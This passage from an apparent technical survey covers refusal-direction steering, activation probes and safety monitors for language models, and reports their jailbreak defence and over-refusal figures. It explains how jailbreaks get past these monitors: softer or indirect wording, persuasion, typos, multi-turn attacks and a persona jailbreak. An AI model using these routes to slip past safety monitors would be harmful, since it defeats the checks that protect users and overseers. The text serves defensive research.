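AlphaSteer tries to leave the model's behavior on benign prompts unchanged, so a model that already refuses a benign prompt will probably still refuse it. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct these refusals as well.

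Their method relies on two regularities that they measured in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The first, which they call the Rejection Law, concerns a prompt's position along the refusal direction. The further a harmful prompt lies from the refusal side, the stronger the push it needs before the model refuses, and the relationship is almost a straight line. They therefore set the strength of the push towards refusal as:

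λᵣ = aᵣ × (position along the refusal direction) + bᵣ

To find the two constants, they took harmful prompts that the model had answered, increased the push for each one until the model refused, and fitted a line to the results.

This rule alone would cause over-refusal, because some benign prompts also lie far from the refusal side. The second regularity, the Harmfulness Law, distinguishes these prompts from jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmful prompts that the model answered from the average for benign prompts that it answered. Jailbreaks lie near the harmful end of the resulting direction, and benign prompts lie closer to the benign end. The closer a prompt is to the benign end, the more strongly the method pushes the model towards answering. They fitted this second strength, λ_c, on benign OR-Bench prompts that the models had wrongly refused, then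 adjusted both lines with a small grid search.

The steered activation is:

x′ = x + λᵣ v + λ_c v_c

Here v is the refusal direction and v_c is the part of the second direction that lies along v. Both terms therefore move the activation along the same line, as in AlphaSteer, and the second direction affects only how far the activation moves.

They tested AdaSteer on seven kinds of jailbreak, six of them also in Sheng's tests. Over-refusal is the average of XSTest and OKTest, another set of harmless questions with alarming words. These are the percentages before and after:

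| Model | Defence success rate | Over-refusal rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 → 91.9 | 5.6 → 2.2 | 50.0 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 → 91.7 | 5.0 → 8.9 | 50.0 → 48.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3 → 85.9 | 13.8 → 7.2 | 50.0 → 48.3 |

On Llama and Gemma, AdaSteer roughly halved over-refusal while stopping far more attacks, which constant steering could not do at any strength. On Qwen, over-refusal rose. The push towards answering also creates a risk that AlphaSteer's design tries to avoid. If a jailbreak resembles benign prompts along the second direction, AdaSteer would push the model towards answering it.

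### Carrying a text direction over to images

Harmful images are harder to collect than harmful text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) therefore applies refusal directions computed from text to models that also accept images and video.

In a first experiment, they made the push proportional to how far the activation already pointed along the direction:

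x′ = x + α (x · r̂) r̂

The method pushes a prompt that leans towards refusal further that way, and pushes one that leans the other way towards being answered. At most layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carries over to images. But at one layer of Gemma 3, almost any image moved the activations towards refusal, and the model also refused 96.4% of the safe images.

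To correct this, D'Incà and colleagues fed each model randomly coloured images, which have no content, and subtracted their average activation. Activations for unsafe images then mostly leaned towards refusal, and those for safe images towards acceptance. Their final method, MARS, drops the push towards acceptance and does nothing if the corrected projection is negative. If the projection is positive, MARS pushes towards refusal by the distance from the activation to the nearer of two average activations, one for text prompts that the model answered and one for those it refused.

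MARS is therefore still partly a gate. It uses the projection only to determine whether to steer and sets the size of the push from the distance, so an image that scores just above zero gets a full-sized push.

The researchers asked five models to caption pairs of safe and unsafe images. The last column shows accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. All figures are percentages before and after MARS:

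| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images. Qwen3.5 is the exception in the table. It lost a quarter of its MMMU score while refusing hardly any safe images, and a test of over-refusal on captions alone would have missed that loss. On video jailbreaks, refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL.

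D'Incà and colleagues detected refusals by phrase matching, which probably makes some of these results look better than they are. On a set of image jailbreaks, InternVL with MARS gave a refusal phrase in 88.3% of its replies, but a safety classifier judged only 79.8% of the replies safe. At least 8% of the replies therefore contained a refusal phrase but were still judged unsafe.

### Tying refusal to harmfulness in the weights

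*LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights instead of its activations. It trains two linear classifiers at each layer. One gives an answer vector, a, which separates prompts the model answers from those it refuses. The other gives a benign vector, b, which separates benign prompts from harmful ones. In all 12 models studied, these vectors were nearly at right angles, much like the refusal and harmfulness directions in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

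A model's decision to answer a request can conflict with its judgement of whether the request is safe, and this is enough to motivate the method. Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two are independent. Two directions can be at right angles even if prompts that score high on one usually score high on the other, and the unedited models refused nearly all plainly harmful requests.

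The edit makes a layer's output along a copy its output along b. If W is the matrix that produces the output, the new matrix is:

W′ = W + (k W b − W a) aᵀ

Here k matches the typical size of the two signals. Since a has length one, multiplying out gives W′a = kWb. The layer's output along the answer vector is now k times what its output along the benign vector would have been. This is the smallest change to the weights that has this effect. Editing one layer alters the input to later ones, so Zhang and colleagues recompute the vectors and repeat the edit up to 30 times, keeping the version that does best on validation prompts. The edited model runs at its normal speed, but an operator can't turn the defence up or down for a single prompt.

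Across the 12 models, attack success fell by an average of 18.5 percentage points and over-refusal by 22 points. The edited models kept 95.9% of their scores on six general tests, compared with 94.5% for AlphaSteer. Zhang and colleagues also report an average F1 score of 0.77 for LLM-VA, which is 11.45% higher in relative terms than AlphaSteer's score of about 0.69. The unedited models averaged 0.56.

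This F1 score counts each answered benign prompt as a success, so it favours models that answer more prompts. A model that answered every prompt, harmful or not, would score 0.67 on this test, close to AlphaSteer's result. The test sets were also small, with 50 prompts from each of four collections, and Zhang and colleagues selected prompts that the original models had handled wrongly. This selection favours methods that correct existing over-refusal over methods designed to leave responses to benign prompts unchanged.

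Most of the gain disappeared on five collections that weren't used in training. The F1 scores for the 12 models average 0.70 without any defence, 0.69 with AlphaSteer and 0.73 with LLM-VA. On Llama-3.1-8B, LLM-VA cut over-refusal on XSTest from 16.6% to 6.6%, but the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered in one collection rose from 0.6% to 7.7%. On these prompts, the edit seems mainly to have made Llama more likely to answer both harmless and harmful requests.

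The same experiment independently tests AlphaSteer's protection for benign prompts. With AlphaSteer, over-refusal on OR-Bench rose in eight of the 12 models, for example from 48.2% to 61.9% in Llama. OR-Bench prompts sound harmful, so they are likely to have components along w even when everyday instructions don't. In Qwen3 4B, the share of plain harmful requests answered rose from 1% to 34%. This looks like a problem with this version of AlphaSteer rather than with its design, because a push towards refusal shouldn't have this effect. However, w · x can be negative for some prompts, which would push them towards being answered.

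### What TERM adds, and why these scores are hard to compare

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, rank their own method above seven other defences. TERM uses no refusal direction. While the model writes its reply, TERM measures how widely one layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, and compares this with how widely it did so at the end of the prompt. If attention stays more spread out than before, a control signal C builds up, and TERM multiplies what the layer adds to the residual stream by:

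ω = 1 − βC, kept between −1 and 1

With β = 9, the value used for Llama, the layer's contribution falls to zero when C reaches 0.11 and is fully reversed at 0.22. TERM therefore weakens or reverses the model's own computation without adding anything new.

Reported average defence success was 97.0% on Llama, 98.4% on Qwen and 89.3% on Gemma, and over-refusal on XSTest and OKTest fell to 1.4%, 0.6% and 6.8% respectively. GSM8K accuracy fell by 2.7 points on Llama, 3.8 on Qwen and 0.1 on Gemma. It isn't clear why the method works. The spread of attention separates harmful requests from mathematics problems very well, but at many layers it hardly separates harmful requests from ordinary harmless instructions. Without the comparison with the prompt, Llama's over-refusal rose to 78%, but the number of prompt tokens used in the comparison made no difference.

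The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks because Dang and colleagues probably reused the AdaSteer paper's results for the seven other defences. The average defence success rates they report for those defences match that paper's to two decimal places on all three models. Their separate comparison with AlphaSteer also repeats the scores from Sheng's paper. It compares TERM's 97.0% on Llama with AlphaSteer's 91.8% for the six kinds of jailbreak that both papers used.

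Those six attacks have the same names in both papers but apparently not the same prompts or settings. Unsteered Qwen stopped 25% of the prompts from AIM, a jailbreak that assigns the model an amoral persona, in Sheng's tests and 92% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Results for the older defences that both teams ran also differ widely. Surgical, the calibrated vector described earlier, stopped 80% of attacks on Qwen and 42% on Gemma in Sheng's paper, but 40% on Qwen and 79% on Gemma in Zhao's. Three people worked on both papers, and both teams used GPT-4o as the judge.

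Results for the same method on the same model can differ by 40 points, far more than the 5 points between TERM and AlphaSteer or the zero between AlphaSteer and AdaSteer on Llama. The before-and-after changes within each paper are more reliable, and they support all three methods over constant steering. To rank the three, someone would need to run them on the same jailbreak prompts, tune each equally carefully, and compare their defence success at the same over-refusal rate.

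## Reading the direction as a monitor

An operator can also use a refusal direction to monitor the model's activations without adding it to them. Because monitoring leaves the activations unchanged, it can't garble the model's replies or make the model worse at mathematics, as steering can. How much monitoring affects benign users depends on how many of their prompts the monitor flags and what the operator does with the flagged prompts.

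### From a direction to a score

The simplest score is the projection x · r̂ of one token's activation at one layer. Longer activation vectors tend to have larger projections, so many monitors use the cosine similarity instead, which doesn't depend on length.

An operator can set a threshold by scoring a large sample of benign prompts and picking the value that only a small share of them exceed. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) used 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, after removing conversations labelled toxic. It set each monitor's threshold at the score that 1% of these messages exceeded. This method fixes the false positive rate in advance and requires no harmful prompts, but the operator has to accept whatever recall results.

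Counting flags in a sample is safer than calculating the threshold from an average and a standard deviation. If benign scores followed a bell curve, 1% of them would lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. For Karne's refusal direction, the top 1% began at 3.44 standard deviations, so some benign prompts scored far higher than a bell curve would predict.

The false positive rate also holds only for traffic similar to the data used to set the threshold. Thresholds set on WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of conversations.

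### What can follow a flag

When the monitor flags a prompt, an operator can block it, return a fixed refusal, or switch on steering. With blocking or a fixed refusal, every false positive is an over-refusal.

Another option is to send flagged prompts to a slower and more accurate check. If a monitor flags 5% of benign prompts and the second check wrongly confirms one in 50 of those, the system refuses only 0.1% of benign prompts. The operator can therefore set a low threshold for the monitor, which matters because harmful prompts that the monitor misses never reach the second check.

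Human review need not interrupt the user at all, but the reviewer may see a harmful prompt only after the model has answered it.

### Refusal or harmfulness

A monitor that reads the refusal direction will probably miss successful jailbreaks, because a prompt that stops the model from refusing is likely to score low on refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so they built a monitor called Latent Guard that reads harmfulness instead.

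Latent Guard takes the activation x at the last token of the user's instruction and compares it with the average activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, h and b:

score = average over layers of [cos(x, h) − cos(x, b)]

It flags the prompt if the score is above zero, which means x is more similar to the harmful average. At each layer, the expression in brackets is the projection of x, scaled to length one, onto the difference between the two averages, also scaled to length one. The score is therefore close to a projection onto the harmfulness direction.

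Zhao and colleagues also found evidence that refusal is determined only after the model has represented the request as harmful. When they removed the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, Llama 3 8B refused 58.9% of harmful requests, down from 96%. A jailbreak could therefore prevent refusal without changing how the model represents the request's harmfulness. Strings of optimised characters and jailbreak templates generally made the refusal score negative, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. Persuasion, which rewrites a request to include reasons for complying, sometimes made the harmfulness score negative too.

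The researchers compared Latent Guard with the harm classifier Llama Guard 3. They used jailbreaks that had succeeded, plain harmful requests that the models had answered, and harmless XSTest prompts that the models had refused. Each cell shows the percentage classified correctly by Llama Guard 3, then by Latent Guard:

| Model | Optimised strings | Persuasion | Templates | Plain harmful, answered | Harmless, refused |
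|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 / 100 | 0 / 41.6 | 76 / 100 | 45.5 / 93.9 | 84.4 / 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2 / 91 | 6.8 / 65 | 50 / 100 | 37.3 / 59.3 | 50 / 78.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 97.8 / 100 | 17.8 / 75 | 91.4 / 53.5 | 59.4 / 54.6 | 50 / 91.6 |

Latent Guard did much better on persuasion prompts, though it still missed between 25% and 58% of them. It also passed most of the harmless prompts that the models had refused, so an operator might use it to correct over-refusal. But a threshold of zero doesn't correspond to any particular false positive rate, so these results don't show how often Latent Guard would flag everyday prompts.

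Zhao and colleagues also tested the harmfulness score against an attack on the model's weights. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to answer such requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed.

### Looking for unusual patterns across layers

A monitor can combine refusal scores from several layers and tokens. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built one, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), after defeating an earlier defence, JBShield. JBShield flagged a prompt only if its toxicity and jailbreaking scores both passed their thresholds.

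RTV computes the cosine similarity to the refusal direction at three layers of Llama 3 8B (18, 25 and 32) and at the last five tokens of the prompt. These 15 numbers form a list, f. From 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, Derya and Sunar calculated each group's average list μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the 15 numbers vary together. They then measured how far a new prompt lies from each group:

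d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if the group rarely varies in that way. RTV's score is the smaller of the two distances, so it flags prompts that resemble neither group. It deliberately passes plainly harmful requests, on the assumption that the model will refuse them.

Derya and Sunar set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. RTV flagged seven of 100 harmless prompts and three of 100 plainly harmful ones. It caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had defeated JBShield, and 81% of them when the false positive rate was 1%. Derya and Sunar also tried 50 prompts from each of nine standard jailbreaks. RTV caught every prompt from five of them, including requests translated into Zulu or encoded in Base64. It caught only 72% of the prompts from AutoDAN and 58% of those from PAIR, which uses a language model to write fluent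 jailbreaks. JBShield caught 97% of the AutoDAN prompts and 77% of the PAIR prompts, but it needs examples of each type of attack.

An outlier detector may also flag harmless prompts just because they are unusual. The harmless test prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions, like those used for calibration, so it isn't clear whether RTV would flag a harmless question in Zulu. Derya and Sunar also tested only one model.

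*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) uses outlier detection against fluent jailbreaks, but without a refusal direction. A small trained network splits activations into one part for the goal of a request and another for its framing, and the detector flags unusual framings.

### Trained probes are not refusal directions

Companies that monitor activations in their products use trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input. A linear probe is much like a refusal direction because its score is w · x + b, where x is the activations and w is also a vector. But training chooses w and b to separate labelled examples of harmful and benign text, so adding w to the activations might not make the model refuse the way adding a refusal direction does. A probe may also combine activations from every layer of the model or learn which tokens matter most.

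Probes can learn the wrong distinction from their training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of benign prompts. The probes classified further prompts from the same collections with over 98% accuracy, but detected at most 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which was not in their training data. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts with something innocent but kept the phrasing, for example changing a bomb to bread, the probes still flagged 63–92% of the prompts. They also flagged 40–80% of the safe questions in XSTest.

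Small typing errors can also lower a probe's recall. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on about 168,000 prompts from 29 datasets. The probe read only the last token of the user's message in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding about three typing errors per message, such as a mistyped letter or a wrong punctuation mark, reduced recall from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false positive rate. Changing the threshold could not restore the original performance.

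A typo strongly changes the activation at its own position, but most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens. Averaging over the last 16 tokens therefore limited the loss of recall to 0.9 points. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the probe there limited the loss to 0.6 points. Latent Guard also reads a single token, so typos near the end of a prompt might affect it, though David and colleagues did not test this.

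### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic have both developed probes for their own products, and each combines a probe with a stronger check. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on the results when it deployed probes in Gemini.

They chose the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors. False positives on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on benign security questions 2. This reflects how rare attacks are, and it accepts some mistakes on questions that closely resemble them. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they prompted to classify the same requests:

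| Prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Benign security questions | flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Benign security conversations | flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns | missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks hidden in a story by a language model | missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

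The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash, because the model has already computed the activations. Neither monitor is better on every kind of prompt. When the probe decided the clear cases and Flash decided the uncertain 8%, the overall error was lower than with either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

The probe's design mattered most for very long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks placed among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The selected probe, which uses the highest score from any ten-token window, missed 3%.

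Anthropic's system also monitors the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that scores each conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the model writes, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The score is smoothed over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word doesn't trigger a flag. If the probe flags the conversation, a separate classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores it, and the system decides from a weighted average of the two scores.

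Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 of the flagged conversations. If the probe had blocked conversations by itself at the same threshold, it would have refused the full 5.5%.

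The system cost 3.5% as much to run as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. A version that used a small language model instead of the probe for the first check cost 27.8% as much as the previous generation and refused 0.036% of traffic. Using the probe therefore made the system much cheaper to run but slightly increased refusals. In a separate test, the probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

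### Monitors miss the requests that the model answers

Recall counts every harmful request equally, including those the model would have refused anyway. Karne measured recall separately on the harmful requests a model answers, where a monitor can make a difference.

The test used 647 harmful requests from HarmBench and two similar collections. A language model rewrote each request so that it had indirect, direct and blunt versions. Two language models checked that the versions asked for the same thing, and two people confirmed this for 97% and 100% of a sample. They distinguished the direct and blunt versions less reliably.

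Karne then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 requests in their blunt form, 71 in their direct form and 340 in their indirect form. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both judged at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request.

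Seven monitors, including a rebuilt Latent Guard, used thresholds that flagged 1% of the WildChat messages. The recall figures below are for indirect requests. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests a monitor failed to flag in a form that the model answered:

| Monitor | Input | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 26% | 4% | 321 |
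| Qwen3Guard | text | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | text | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | text | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | activations | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | activations | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | activations | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Latent Guard flagged about 285 of the 647 indirect requests, a recall of 44%. The model already refused about 203 of the flagged requests, so adding the monitor stopped about 82 more and raised the share stopped from 47% to 60%.

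The monitors that read activations still ranked harmful requests well. An indirect harmful request scored higher than a random benign message 83–92% of the time, depending on the monitor. But at a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of benign messages, the monitors missed most of the requests that the model answered. Even at a 10% false positive rate, Latent Guard missed 170 of the 344 requests.

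The gap between refused and answered requests was small for gpt-oss-safeguard on indirect requests but much larger on direct ones. Karne found the same overall pattern when testing the text guards with a second model, Qwen3-32B.

### Why the model and the monitors fail together

Karne attributes the gap to how explicitly requests are worded. Softer wording lowers the model's own harmfulness score, which makes the model more likely to answer and a monitor that reads the score less likely to flag the request. For the 344 requests, the softer version that the model answered scored an average of 3.8 standard deviations lower on the harmfulness direction than the blunt version. The model answering only the milder requests can't explain this drop, because the comparison is between different wordings of the same request.

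The refusal score fell too, by 5.7 standard deviations. A monitor on the refusal direction would have flagged 94% of the refused indirect requests and 27% of the answered ones, while a monitor on the harmfulness direction would have flagged 66% and 24%. Reading harmfulness therefore gave no advantage here. It can help when a jailbreak lowers only the refusal score, but indirect wording can lower both scores, as persuasion can.

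Text guards also seem to depend on explicitness. Karne computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations when requests are worded bluntly instead of indirectly. Karne then added this change to the guard's activations while it processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The guard flagged 26% of these requests without the addition, 91% with half of the change added, and 100% with all of it. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

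Removing the harmfulness direction from the added vector reduced the effect, but the guard still flagged 85% of requests at full strength. With a vector computed entirely from harmless prompts in indirect and blunt wording, it flagged 96%. This suggests bluntness can make the guard flag a request even when its apparent harmfulness doesn't change. Karne treats this as supporting evidence, not proof, because other directions could also represent harm.

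### Combining monitors

Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, and the best pair caught only slightly more requests than the best single monitor at the same false positive rate. Using several monitors together would catch many more if their mistakes were unrelated. When either monitor could flag a request, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. But the pair had a false positive rate of 1.8%, and at that rate the best single monitor missed only 116.

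Under this rule, no pair beat the best single monitor when Karne held each pair to a 1% false positive rate. Averaging the two monitors' rankings helped only one pair, which missed 133 requests. All seven monitors together missed 184 requests, which was worse than the best one alone.

Cunningham and colleagues got a better result by averaging the scores of their probe and external classifier. The combination stopped more attacks than either one alone at the same refusal rate on WildChat, and their errors were more independent than those of a pair of external classifiers. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Anthropic's monitors specialise in a few kinds of weapon and can use the reply, which may be explicit even if the request is not, while Karne's monitors cover many kinds of harm and use only the request. An operator should therefore measure how much a second monitor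 adds at a fixed false positive rate, on requests that the model answers.

### Retraining a guard on different wordings

Karne also retrained Qwen3Guard so that its decisions would depend less on wording. The training set included 450 of the 647 requests, and the recall figures below come from the indirect versions of 105 other requests, all of which Gemma had answered. Each version of the guard had a new threshold set at 1% of WildChat messages:

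| Training data | Recall on answered requests | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Safe XSTest questions flagged | Average recall on 24 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as originally worded | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
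| The same, plus measures against false positives | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. The only indirect examples in its training data were harmful, so it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings fixed most of this problem.

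The guard still flagged 9.4% of XSTest's safe questions. To reduce this, Karne added harmless prompts that contain alarming words, again in three wordings, and penalised the guard for changing its original verdicts on harmless text. This cut false positives on XSTest to 4.8% but lowered recall on persuasive requests by 13 points.

Another attempted remedy, adding benign OR-Bench prompts, hardly changed the XSTest result and cancelled the gain on the 24 other tests. OR-Bench prompts often approach a sensitive subject indirectly, as persuasive jailbreaks do, so the guard seems to have learned to treat this style as safe.

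Retraining still worked better than loosening the threshold. The original guard reached 68% recall on the answered requests only at a 10% false positive rate on WildChat, and at that threshold it flagged 11.2% of the XSTest questions. Karne retrained only text guards, so it is unknown whether training probes on such matched wordings, or computing a harmfulness direction from them, would also close the gap.

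## Attackers who adapt, and how other defences compare

Most of the defence success rates so far, including AlphaSteer's 92–98%, come from fixed attack prompts, which researchers wrote or collected before testing the defence. A real attacker can see that a prompt has failed and try another, and someone with a copy of the model can run it without the defence.

### Fixed prompts, repeated attempts and access to the weights

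Testing a defence on fixed prompts measures how well it stops attacks already in circulation. Attackers often tune such prompts against the undefended model, so the prompts may fail just because the defence has changed how the model behaves. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that the defence would stop someone who tunes a prompt against the defended model.

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. Suppose each attempt at a harmful request works with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

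1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence stops 98% of single prompts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 75 times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests never work however often the attacker tries, and an operator can suspend an account after repeated flags. In a conversation, the attacker can also build on the model's earlier replies.

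Steering happens in the operator's software, so anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave it out. It therefore protects only models that people use through a service. A developer who publishes a model's weights has to build the defence into the weights, and other people can then edit or retrain them.

### Adapters trained on a constitution

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested refusal steering against fixed prompts and against attackers who revise their prompts. They compared it with system prompts and with adapters, which are small sets of trained numbers that change a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. Their main model was Qwen3.5-4B.

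Lowet and Kurzeja trained the adapters on text based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude models should behave. Claude Opus 5 generated roughly 18,000 documents from it, mostly stories about an AI character, along with conversations in which an AI advises someone facing a dilemma. The documents contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. They had first trained on successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, but the results carried over poorly to unfamiliar jailbreaks.

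Training on these documents changes a model's style as well as its values. To separate the two, they produced a similar number of control documents from an invented handbook on careful work, which covered everyday tasks and left out ethics. They trained one adapter on each collection, then subtracted the control adapter from the constitution adapter to get a difference adapter, which they built in two forms.

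The weight adapter changes the attention weights W in eight layers:

W′ = W + α (ΔW_constitution − ΔW_control)

The activation adapter adds a vector to the residual stream at all 32 layers:

x′ = x + α [f_constitution(x) − f_control(x)], where f(x) = max(0, w · x + b) v

Here w and v are vectors and b is a number, all learned separately for each layer and each collection. As in AlphaSteer, the size of the push depends on w · x. But v is trained to improve the model's predictions of the documents, rather than computed from refusals. At the layer where Lowet and Kurzeja steered refusal, v was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction.

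They trained both forms on the base version of Qwen, before its chat training, then attached them to the chat version. Each difference adapter has fewer than half a million parameters, compared with more than four billion in the model.

For refusal steering, they used Arditi and colleagues' method and added the direction at every token with α = 0.3. They also tried a more complex method from Sheng's team, but it didn't consistently improve on the plain direction. One of the two system prompts was a few sentences of instructions to refuse harmful requests, and the other was a summary of the constitution, about 4,900 words long.

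### Steering is much weaker over several turns

The table shows attack success rates on Qwen as percentages. The fixed prompts come from four kinds of jailbreak. The next two columns cover repeated single-turn attempts, either with 75 random variations or with another language model revising the prompt. In Crescendo and ActorAttack, a language model adapts its messages over a conversation. Figures for the adapters average three training runs:

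| Defence | Fixed prompts | 75 variations | Revised prompts | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 76.1 | 44.3 | 99.2 | 95.0 |
| Safety system prompt | 13.0 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 96.0 | 90.1 |
| Constitution system prompt | 11.5 | 31.6 | 18.9 | 98.6 | 91.7 |
| Refusal steering | 10.9 | 24.3 | 3.7 | 90.9 | 88.1 |
| Difference activation adapter | 11.5 | 28.7 | 13.8 | 83.9 | 51.0 |
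| Difference weight adapter | 3.9 | 13.0 | 3.1 | 75.3 | 58.8 |

Refusal steering does well even against an attacker who adapts, as long as each attempt is a single prompt. Steering let through almost none of the attacks from the attacker that revised its prompts, while each of the two system prompts let through at least five times as many.

When attacks ran over several turns, however, refusal steering lowered their success rate by an average of only 8 percentage points. The difference adapters lowered it by about 30 points, but attacks still succeeded between 51% and 84% of the time. These rates also depend on the model and the attacker. For instance, O'Brien and colleagues cut Crescendo's success rate on Phi-3 from 56% to 33% by clamping a refusal feature.

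Lowet and Kurzeja don't establish why refusal steering weakens over several turns, but it may be because each message in a gradual conversation sounds mild. Karne found that less explicit wording lowers both the harmfulness and refusal scores, so a fixed steering strength may no longer be enough to cause a refusal.

Lowet and Kurzeja tested defences in long conversations by placing up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a fixed jailbreak. As the text grew longer, the system prompts became less effective and eventually did worse than no system prompt at all. Refusal steering and the difference adapters remained effective, probably because they act at every token, whereas the model's attention to the system prompt weakens with distance. The experiment used only one family of jailbreaks because the success of the others varied too much with length even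 without a defence.

### The adapters cost more in coding and tool use

Refusal steering and the difference adapters each raised over-refusal by 10–18 percentage points, averaged over XSTest and the hard subset of OR-Bench. Unsteered Qwen already refused 76% of the OR-Bench prompts, which left little room for an increase there. On XSTest alone, the adapters raised over-refusal by about twice as much as refusal steering did.

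BigCodeBench tests programming, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. All figures are percentages:

| Measure | Unsteered | Refusal steering | Activation adapter | Weight adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe XSTest questions refused | 5.0 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 24.3 |
| MMLU correct | 73.8 | 73.3 | 70.9 | 69.6 |
| GSM8K correct | 96.2 | 96.1 | 91.6 | 94.0 |
| BigCodeBench tasks passed | 45.8 | 43.9 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
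| BFCL correct | 78.3 | 77.4 | 65.2 | 64.0 |

The weight adapter cut Qwen's coding score by almost half, although Lowet and Kurzeja call the coding and tool-use losses moderate. Refusal steering barely affected any of the four ability tests. An operator of a coding assistant might therefore prefer refusal steering despite its weakness over several turns, while the adapters' losses matter less for a service that only answers questions.

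The difference adapters seem to improve how well the model separates attacks from benign questions. We can measure this separation with d′, calculated from the average multi-turn defence success rate and the XSTest refusals. It is about −0.2 both with and without refusal steering, which means that Qwen was more likely to refuse a safe XSTest question than to resist a multi-turn attack. With the adapters, d′ is between 0.2 and 0.3, so they do more than lower the threshold for refusal.

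Results varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed. One weight adapter lowered multi-turn attack success by an average of 25 points and raised over-refusal on XSTest by 7. Another lowered attack success by 41 points and raised over-refusal by 35. An operator would need to train several adapters and test each one.

### Changing the strength

Comparing methods at only one strength each can favour whichever has the better setting. Lowet and Kurzeja therefore tested refusal steering at strengths of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, and the difference adapters at four strengths from 0.5 to 1.25.

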